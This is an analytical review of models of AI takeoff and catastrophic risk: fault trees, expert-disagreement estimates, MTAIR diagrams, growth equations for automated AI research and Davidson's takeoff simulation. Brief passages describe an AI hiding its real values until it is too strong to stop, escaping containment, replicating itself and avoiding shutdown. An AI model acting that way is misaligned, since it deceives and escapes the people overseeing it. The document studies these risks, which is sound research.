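Developers might build several safety measures into a seed AI before takeoff, such as safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI improves, and openness to correction during training. Nobody knows whether one measure would be enough or all are necessary, so Barrett and Baum mark the gate "AND/OR?" in their diagram and suggest assigning a probability to each version. Suppose there are four measures and each independently has a 30 percent chance of failing (an invented number). Safety then fails with probability 0.8 percent if any one measure is enough, and 76 percent if all four are necessary. Finding out which gate is right would matter much more than refining the 30 percent.

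They also add parts of an influence diagram, which includes decisions as well as uncertain events. An arrow from "review boards" to each type of seed AI project, for instance, means that a board could change that project's chance of success. The decision to encourage safety research has 30 such arrows, because the tree repeats the same failure types for several approaches to safe goals, and each arrow could have a different strength.

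Barrett and Baum treated each event as either true or false and assigned no probabilities, because they considered many of the probabilities highly uncertain and thought that rigorous estimates would need much more research. They were least confident about the branch on safe goals, where researchers did not agree on what safety requires. In this form, readers can use the tree to check whether a proposed scenario reaches the top event and which single condition would block it, but not whether the six conditions are likely or whether the list omits another route to catastrophe.

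### One branch with a shared cause

Multiplying the probabilities of two failures is risky when they have a common cause. Barrett and Baum mention a possible one, the date when the seed AI is created. Some researchers think that a seed AI created earlier would take off more slowly, because its hardware and programming tools would be less advanced, and a slower takeoff would be easier to contain. If so, the date would affect both stages of containment.

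The following numbers are invented. Early and late creation are equally likely, and once the date is fixed, the two failures are independent.

| Invented chance that | Early seed AI | Late seed AI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| takeoff limits fail | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| containment of the superintelligence fails | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| both fail | 2% | 56% | 29% |

The chance of both failures is 29 percent, because they tend to occur together when the seed AI comes late. Multiplying their overall chances of 50 and 40 percent, as if the failures were independent, would give 20 percent. At an OR gate, the same shared cause would lower the result from 70 to 61 percent.

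A shared cause can also make an AND gate's result too high. Barrett and Baum note that an early seed AI leaves less time to work out how to make its goals safe. Suppose this work fails with probability 90 percent if the seed AI is early and 50 percent if it is late, or 70 percent overall. The chance that containment and goal safety both fail is then about 15 percent, but multiplying 29 percent by 70 percent gives 20 percent. Multiplying all three overall chances gives 14 percent, which is close to the correct figure only because the two errors nearly cancel.

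Multiplication is always valid if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. In the example, takeoff limits fail 50 percent of the time, and containment of the superintelligence fails in 58 percent of those cases, so both fail 29 percent of the time. The tree can stay as it is, but the analyst has to ask experts how likely each step is given the earlier ones, which is a harder question.

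### Putting numbers on the tree

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) assigns probabilities to the conditions at the top of the tree to compare the views of Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It treats the first, second and sixth conditions as certain and estimates the probabilities of the other three from each man's arguments.

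| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% |
| Catastrophe (the product) | 51% | 10% |

The containment estimates differ because Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about deception. Bostrom thinks an AI could hide its real values until it is too strong to stop, while Goertzel expects a less capable AI to reveal its real values first. Baum and colleagues weighted each estimate by how convincing they found the argument behind it, and got a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. They warn that they made the estimates with little effort, mainly for illustration, and that some could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They also think 25 percent is probably too high, because it assumes that someone is certain to create a seed AI.

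Averaging the two men's estimates for each condition and then multiplying the averages yields 26 percent. This method assumes that whether Bostrom is right about deception is independent of whether he is right about goals. If one of the two men is right about everything, with equal chances, the answer is the average of 51 and 10 percent, or about 31 percent. The inputs are the same, so the five-point difference comes entirely from the assumption about dependence.

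The paper's practical example also involves dependence, because cutting an AI off from the outside world makes containment less likely to fail but may make it harder for the AI to learn human values. Bostrom favours strong confinement and Goertzel opposes it, and the table suggests why each position is coherent. On Bostrom's numbers, the chance of failing to make the goals safe is 90 percent and can rise by at most a ninth, so confinement lowers the total risk if it cuts the chance of containment failure by more than a tenth. On Goertzel's numbers, the chance of failing to make the goals safe could rise from 40 percent to 100, which would outweigh even a halving of the chance of containment failure. Baum and colleagues do not estimate how strongly confinement affects either condition, so their model cannot settle the dispute.

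### MTAIR's takeoff module

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger attempt to map disagreements about catastrophic AI risk. It builds on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and the team implemented it in Analytica, a program for influence diagrams. Most nodes are disputed questions. An arrow from one question to another means that the answer to the first should change one's beliefs about the second, even if the first doesn't affect the second causally. For example, an arrow runs from the expected date of advanced AI to the number of breakthroughs still needed, because an early date would suggest that few remain.

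The part on takeoff, which *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains, starts when machines can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. It has four outputs:

- whether there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress until growth is nearly vertical over a large range;
- whether capability will jump around the human level for some other reason;
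- how fast the economy will grow afterwards;
- whether many comparably powerful systems will share the capability or a few will hold it.

An explosion through software requires three conditions to hold at once, so they form an AND gate. Further gains in intelligence must not become harder at a rapidly growing rate, there must be no ceiling just above the human level, and progress must depend on earlier gains in intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. An explosion can also come through hardware, if AI designs and builds more hardware to run more AI.

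In the model, the likelihood of a sudden jump depends on whether a few breakthroughs remain or whether the last piece is a "missing gear" that makes everything else work. A brain emulation, for example, might do almost nothing until the last piece is in place. If there is no explosion, the model estimates the new growth rate mainly from the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Extrapolating from these alone, the economy might next double every few days or weeks. The model then adjusts this rate for how hard further improvements are.

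The MTAIR team uses the four outputs to summarize how it understands three well-known views and a sceptical one. The economist Robin Hanson expects a new and much faster era of growth without an intelligence explosion.

| Output | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | yes | yes | no | no |
| Jump without self-improvement | yes | no | no | no |
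| Growth afterwards | ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | ever faster, after complete doublings of about a year | doubling every few weeks to months | doubling every few years or more slowly |
| Many comparable systems | no | yes | yes | yes |

The table is most useful for understanding the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Both expect an intelligence explosion, so evidence that AI speeds up AI research would not by itself favour either of them. They disagree about whether there will be a jump before the feedback takes hold, which in the diagram depends on questions about missing gears and remaining breakthroughs. This also explains why they disagree about concentration, since one project would presumably reach a jump first. Hanson and the sceptic differ only on how fast the economy will grow, largely because they disagree about how well the earlier revolutions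 predict the next one.

Other disagreements get new names but become no easier to resolve. To deny an explosion, Hanson would have to reject the hardware route and at least one of the three software conditions, but the table does not show which conditions he rejects. The condition about difficulty restates Yudkowsky's question about the returns to reinvesting intelligence. Under the growth rule, Yudkowsky and Christiano also get the same answer, because any explosion leads to ever-faster growth. The difference in the third row, which is the one that matters for Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, therefore has to come from outside that rule.

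Counting breakthroughs raises a similar problem. MTAIR's provisional scale calls nine or fewer "few" and 10 to 100 "intermediate", but the team had not settled what counts as a breakthrough. The model also treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly the same thing. In the team's example, a language model's accuracy on a test rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, exactly on trend, but the improved version can plan a year ahead instead of a day. Whether this is a jump depends on which quantity the node refers to.

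*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which people worried about AI and sceptics looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. By contrast, MTAIR's question about missing gears has no such test.

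### How far MTAIR was quantified

The takeoff module stayed mostly qualitative. At the time of the post, the team was still planning the probability distribution for growth rates, and a key node about hardware had only a fixed likelihood for each type of AI. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* goes further with a narrower risk, cyberattacks. It combines how often attackers try, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it does to estimate the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. Takeoff modellers have no comparable record of attempts to work from.

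When MTAIR did produce a fully numerical model, it used a different argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* takes six probabilities from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues step by step from the feasibility of AI systems that can plan strategically to a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Reviewers of the report disagreed widely about the steps, so the model can replace each single probability with a spread of possible values. It treats these spreads as independent. For two uncertain estimates x and y, the average of the product is

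E[xy] = E[x] · E[y] + cov(x, y)

where the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if people who give a high estimate for one step tend to give a high estimate for the other. It accounts for the gap between 26 and 31 percent in the comparison of Bostrom and Goertzel. The article acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero, but the model leaves them out.

Carlsmith's single estimates multiply to about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. As the uncertainty about each step grows, the median of the result falls to about 0.75 percent, which misleadingly suggests that greater uncertainty makes AI safer. The mean, which matters for most decisions, hardly changes, because a few very high values offset the many low ones. If the model instead assumes catastrophe unless people solve six problems, survival is the product of six uncertain numbers, and greater uncertainty makes AI seem more dangerous.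 Whether catastrophe or survival should sit above the AND gate is a major disagreement, and Carlsmith's model can represent only the first view.

### Loops without a simulation

MTAIR's diagram contains no cycles, so the feedback at the centre of Good's argument appears only as a yes-or-no node. Causal-loop diagrams show feedback directly. They come from system dynamics, a method for modelling how quantities build up and affect each other over time. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it.

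Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, drew such a diagram for nations competing over AI. As a nation's AI capability grows, it needs more chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. Shortages lead it to invest in new capacity, which arrives after a delay. If the capacity arrives in time, demand grows again; otherwise, growth stalls. Each nation sees its rival's progress as a threat and invests more, which can start an arms race. Each can also try to damage the other's supplies, for instance through cyberattacks or drone strikes on data centres.

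Clancy and Naugle expect AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, growing quickly while resources are plentiful and levelling off at their limits. They present this curve as a hypothesis and leave simulation to future work. A causal-loop diagram alone does not determine the curve's shape, because systems with the same diagram can behave differently. In the delayed logistic equation from population ecology, one of the simplest equations with growth and a delayed limit, the outcome depends on the initial growth rate multiplied by the delay. For a quantity that at first doubles every year, a six-month delay gives a smooth S-curve, but a three-year delay gives booms and busts that never die out.

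The paper's supplement contains some of the numbers that a simulation would need. Clancy and Naugle checked one component by calculating how long known AI models should have taken to train, and their results ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported durations. Other values are much less certain. Clancy and Naugle arbitrarily assume that five leading models make a new generation of AI, and they list growth rates for training compute of 1.35-fold a year and of 2.4- to 3-fold a year, which over five years give increases of about fourfold and of 80- to 240-fold. One worked example reduces 0.4 units of computing power to a tenth but still gives the result as 0.4. This error does not affect the diagram, but in a simulation it would overstate the usable computing power tenfold.

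The diagram can help an analyst find where a shortage or an attack might slow a nation down. The analyst cannot use it to test whether competition leads to a takeoff, because Clancy and Naugle exclude improvements in the efficiency of training methods. The levelling-off they expect is therefore not evidence against a software intelligence explosion, which depends on such improvements.

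## Growth equations for AI that improves AI

Most growth equations for takeoff center on improvements in the efficiency of AI software, which Clancy and Naugle leave out. These equations address Yudkowsky's 2013 question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and how much more it gains by reinvesting that gain. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier stated the assumption behind Good's argument as a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

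The thesis is false in Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that w units of work improve an AI by the natural logarithm of w, and that the AI adds each improvement to its next effort. A million units of work then yield an improvement of 13.81551. Adding that to the million units raises the next improvement to 13.81552, and further rounds add almost nothing.

### The equation and the returns parameter

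Economists already had an equation for research that gets harder as it goes on, which Charles Jones published in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort, roughly the size of the research workforce. The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant workforce improves the software by a constant percentage each year. If β is positive, that percentage falls as the software improves.

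Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that software quality doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. If λ is 1 and β is 2, r is 0.5, and a company needs four times as many researchers each time its software quality doubles to keep the growth rate constant.

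When a company that has fully automated its research improves its software, it gets a larger effective workforce without hiring anyone. Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. If A measures how efficiently an AI system runs, doubling A lets the company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If A measures how efficiently a system trains, raising A gives the company better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce also grows in proportion to A in this second case, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

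In both cases E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

The growth rate is now c · A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1. With A = 1 and a growth rate of g at the start, the solutions are:

| Condition | Solution | Successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| λ > β (r above 1) | A = [1 − (λ−β)gt]^(−1/(λ−β)) | get shorter, with a singularity at t = 1/((λ−β)g) |
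| λ = β (r equal to 1) | A = e^(gt) | all take the same time |
| λ < β (r below 1) | A = [1 + (β−λ)gt]^(1/(β−λ)) | get longer, but never stop |

Even with r below 1, progress doesn't fizzle out in Yudkowsky's sense. If λ is 0.5 less than β, quality still grows with the square of time, which could be very fast if automation starts with a high growth rate. Ord notes that diminishing returns of this form can never halt progress by themselves, because the equation has no ceiling. (He uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.)

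### Seventeen months to a tenfold growth rate

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Because the difference is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes 76 percent as long as the doubling before it. The growth rate rises tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. Chan and colleagues conservatively round up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The equation reaches its singularity roughly two months later.

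The 4.5 months is the estimated time for software improvements alone to halve the computing power needed to train a system of a given quality. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the two exponents for three subfields of AI research in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), and Chan and colleagues average their central estimates. Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with no acceleration.

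A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord's version of Jones's equation caps λ at 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. If λ is lowered to 1 and β is reduced to keep r the same, reaching a tenfold growth rate takes about 23 months instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

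The example also starts from today's pace, although full automation would probably bring a much larger workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If each run counts as one researcher's workday, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million full-time researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ, though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

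With λ = 1.40, the equation implies that a thousandfold increase in E would make progress about 16,000 times faster overnight, which is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such equations may fail for very large workforces. Economists have tested them on growth of a few percent a year, and some problems have to be solved one after another however many researchers there are.

### Estimating r from history

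If research effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson (2025) use this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They collected measurements of how long AI software takes to double in efficiency, that is, to reach the same performance with half the computing power.

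Measured doubling times vary widely. The doubling time was 16 months for training image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2019, and 25 days for the video game Dota, though over a much shorter period. It was about 8 months for training language models, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14. The cost of running language models of equal performance halved about every 3.6 months, but some of this drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for both training and running language models.

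The denominator matters just as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, doubling in a little under 10 months. With Eth and Davidson's 6-month doubling time, that gives an r of about 1.6. Using 8 months instead gives 1.2, and 3.6 months gives 2.7.

Tadepalli also compares published estimates, including those from a second Forethought study, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, and from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), in which Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess.

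| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | not given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most central values are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration. But all of these studies draw on a period when computing power was also growing rapidly, and Chan and colleagues warn that this probably biases r upwards. Some software improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of computing power in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind.

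Most estimates of r are biased downwards because they ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and better tool use. The measure of research effort can err in either direction. Ho and Whitfill count the people who publish in a field, which misses progress that comes from neighbouring fields. These studies also mostly measure training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends on how many automated researchers a company can run, and therefore on the efficiency of running them.

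### How large an explosion could get

An r above 1 cannot last, because software eventually approaches the limits of what the hardware can do. The size of a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on how far away those limits are. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, ran a Monte Carlo simulation of progress after full automation. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

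The estimated limits come from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the results. When readers objected that the simulation's range was too narrow, one author agreed. A much wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions, so the 20 percent figure may be too low even if the rest of the simulation is right.

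AI could also improve the chips it runs on. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, treats AI as one sector in a network where research in one field speeds up research in others. It derives conditions under which quantities such as automated research labour and economic output become infinite in finite time. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

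A simple extension of the equation shows how software and hardware feedback loops can together accelerate growth even when neither could alone. Suppose the automated workforce is proportional to software quality multiplied by hardware quality. When the workforce doubles, software quality doubles r_S times and hardware quality doubles r_H times, so the workforce doubles another r_S + r_H times. If r_S is 0.7 and r_H is 0.5, the sum is 1.2, so growth accelerates even though neither value reaches 1. This calculation ignores the years it takes to build factories and manufacture new chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because of these delays.

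### Between exponential and singular growth

In the equation so far, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord argues that this is a consequence of raising A to a power. He starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

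t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the integral is finite, there is a singularity. Otherwise, capability is finite at every date, however fast it grows.

| f(A) | Growth of A | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| A | exponential | no |
| A · log A | double exponential: log A itself grows exponentially | no |
| A · (log A)² | exponential of 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |
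| e^A | −log(t* − t), slow until the last moment | yes |

The second row belongs to a class of growth between exponential and singular. Ord thinks it could arise if A is the number of automated researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because larger research communities share more ideas. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. However, even slightly diminishing returns would push growth out of this class, so in continuous time it would be of little practical interest. Ord's stronger argument depends on AI improving in steps.

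### Generation time

Suppose intelligence, I, follows dI/dt = I² and starts at 1. The exact solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Suppose instead that AI can put its gains to use only ten times per unit of time. Each step of 0.1 then adds 0.1 · I², where I is the value at the start of the step. Intelligence rises to 1.1, then 1.22, then 1.37, and reaches only about 6.1 at t = 1. With a hundred steps of 0.01, it reaches about 30. No finite number of steps can reach infinity, because each adds a finite amount.

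A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times (the lengths of the rounds) have a finite sum and capability grows without bound over successive rounds. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies capability by 2^A. A singularity does occur if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, even if that round adds only 1/n to capability.

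For this reason, a falling doubling time is not enough to predict a singularity. If every round takes three months but achieves far more than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at three months.

Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a floor. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and designing a better main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues say training runs can now last three months or more, and suggest that developers could keep improving one model after its main training run. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient algorithms would shorten both training runs and experiments. Either approach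 could lower the floor, but not necessarily to zero.

If the floor in the 17-month example let the company upgrade its automated researchers only once every three months, reaching a tenfold growth rate from the same starting pace would take about 27 months, and there would no longer be a singularity. But this delay isn't much of a safeguard. In the I² example with ten steps per unit of time, intelligence still passes 16,000 at t = 1.5 and 26 million at t = 1.6.

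Ord's own picture of an intelligence explosion has several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. The equations with a singularity could still fit this phase well. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth could settle into a new, much faster exponential if each generation still improves capability by the same proportion. Eventually capability levels off near some ceiling. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how close the faster-than-exponential phase is to ending.

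Later papers have hardly engaged with this argument. Chan and colleagues cite it in a note on how the time between rounds might matter, but their worked example uses continuous time. Tadepalli's model also uses continuous time, and its conditions for sustained acceleration and for a singularity are the same.

Some of these conclusions depend on how one measures capability. A logarithmic scale can make an acceleration disappear, as the Elo scale does for chess programs, but it cannot remove a singularity, because log A becomes infinite whenever A does. A measure with an upper limit, such as success rate, can remove a singularity, because an infinite time horizon would correspond to a success rate of 100 percent.

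### More researchers or better ones

When A measures efficiency, the equations describe a growing number of equally capable researchers. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Eth and Davidson think capability gains may have mattered more than efficiency gains so far, because most of AI's recent economic importance comes from things earlier systems could not do at all.

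Tadepalli objects to treating the two as interchangeable. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks, all of which contribute to progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. The model holds computing power and the number of human researchers fixed.

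An explosion then requires two conditions:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

A 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a lack of work on others, and here it is below 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the remaining human tasks limit progress. If only the share of human tasks shrinks fast enough, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks, without gaining any automated researchers. If both change fast enough, progress can accelerate even though AI never does every task.

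Each condition corresponds to a returns parameter that must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by research growth of 0.86 (both in natural-log units per year) and gets 1.07, barely above the threshold. This estimate gives most weight to the cost of running AI, which determines how many automated researchers a company can afford. For capability, the result is 3.45.

The capability figure relies on METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and uses METR's tasks to estimate how research work is distributed across task lengths. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the work that remains for humans. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, the human share would fall to about 1 percent of its starting value in under two years. However, METR chose its tasks to measure AI systems,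 and they may not represent the work of an AI company. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings for each category.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated draws of the uncertain inputs. Only capability was sufficient in 37 percent, and only efficiency in 7 percent. Tadepalli cautions that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be a separate bottleneck.

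Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

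## Davidson's takeoff simulation and the GATE model of the economy

In a takeoff that lasts years, companies would hire researchers, design better chips and buy more of them, partly with revenue from AI. Tadepalli's model holds computing power and staff fixed, whereas simulations let modellers follow all of these changes at once. One such simulation is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson built for the funder Open Philanthropy and presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023).

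Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Since the measure covers only what AI could do, AI could reach 100 percent while most people still have their jobs. The growth equations for a software intelligence explosion usually start from fully automated AI research, so most of the takeoff period comes before the explosion they describe.

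### Inputs

The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median estimate is 10^36 arithmetic operations using 2020 algorithms, about 300 billion times the largest training run he cites. He bases this largely on "Bio Anchors", a framework by Ajeya Cotra that uses biological brains to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need.

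The other main input is the gap between this requirement and the effective compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, but he considers factors as low as 10 and as high as 100 million plausible. The evidence is indirect. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or a factor of about 90,000. Comparisons of human brain size and IQ suggest a factor of only 10 to 100. If the hardest tasks require training in which an AI thinks for months before it gets feedback, the factor could exceed 100,000.

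### One time step

The program repeats four calculations, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out in more detail:

1. Multiply software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending on the largest training run to get that run's effective compute.
2. Convert effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can automate. In the best-guess run, 10^32 operations correspond to 20 percent and 10^36 to 100 percent.
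3. Combine labour, capital and AI work to calculate the output of the economy, of hardware research and of software research.
4. Use these outputs to update hardware, software, capital and spending for the next step.

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand instead of making it depend on profits. He raises the growth rate once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, when he assumes the world will "wake up" to AI's potential. From then on, the largest training run's share of the world's chips triples each year until it reaches a cap. Total spending on chips doubles about every three years, and the human workforce in software research grows by 25 percent a year. Each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of computing power per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency (the returns parameter r).

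In a simplified calculation that counts only human investment, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once the run can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years. The full program includes more bottlenecks, which raise the time to 12 years. Adding AI's own contribution to research and output lowers it to five.

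### How one scarce input limits output

How much AI helps before it can do everything depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI work and human work. Davidson uses a production function that keeps this elasticity constant, known as a CES function. With two inputs, it is

Y = [a · X^ρ + (1 − a) · H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, X is AI work on the automated tasks, H is human work on the other tasks, and a is the weight of the automated tasks. The elasticity σ is below 1 when ρ is negative. The following example gives the two kinds of task equal weight and keeps human work at 1.

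| AI work | Output if σ = 1/3 | Output if σ = 2/3 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 2.31 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.41 | 3.99 | 1,000 |
| unlimited | 1.41 | 4 | unlimited |

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes σ 2/3. Multiplying AI work by 100 then multiplies output by 3.3, and multiplying AI work by another 10,000 raises output by only about 20 percent more. When ρ is negative, X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows, so output can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ) · H. Only more human work or the automation of more tasks can raise this limit. Economists call this bottleneck a Baumol effect.

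People can also move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If AI automates half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, so output at least doubles and, with ρ = −0.5, can rise up to eightfold. Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). With the same ρ, the upper limit is about 2 at 20 percent automation, 64 at 75 percent and 8,000 at 95 percent. The bottleneck is therefore severe early in a takeoff but loosens quickly if automation keeps advancing.

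Physical capital remains a bottleneck even after AI can do all cognitive work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without extra capital would raise world output about sixfold, although his full *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold. He expects such labour to speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the corresponding constraint is the computing power available for experiments.

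### A median of three years

Davidson ran the program 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. This ruled out many wide gaps and lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. The median takeoff took 2.9 years, less than in the best-guess run, partly because some draws also made AI research easier to automate than other work.

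These are results from 2023, in years from 20 to 100 percent automation, and they apply only if full automation arrives by 2100.

| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, AI software and hardware research | Davidson's own estimate, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 90 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

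Takeoff takes longer in AI research than in the wider economy because it starts earlier. By the time AI can automate 20 percent of the economy, it may already do a much larger share of AI research. Davidson's own estimates are wider than the simulation's because he allows for a sudden jump in capability and for delays in developing and deploying AI, neither of which the program can represent. He also expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation.

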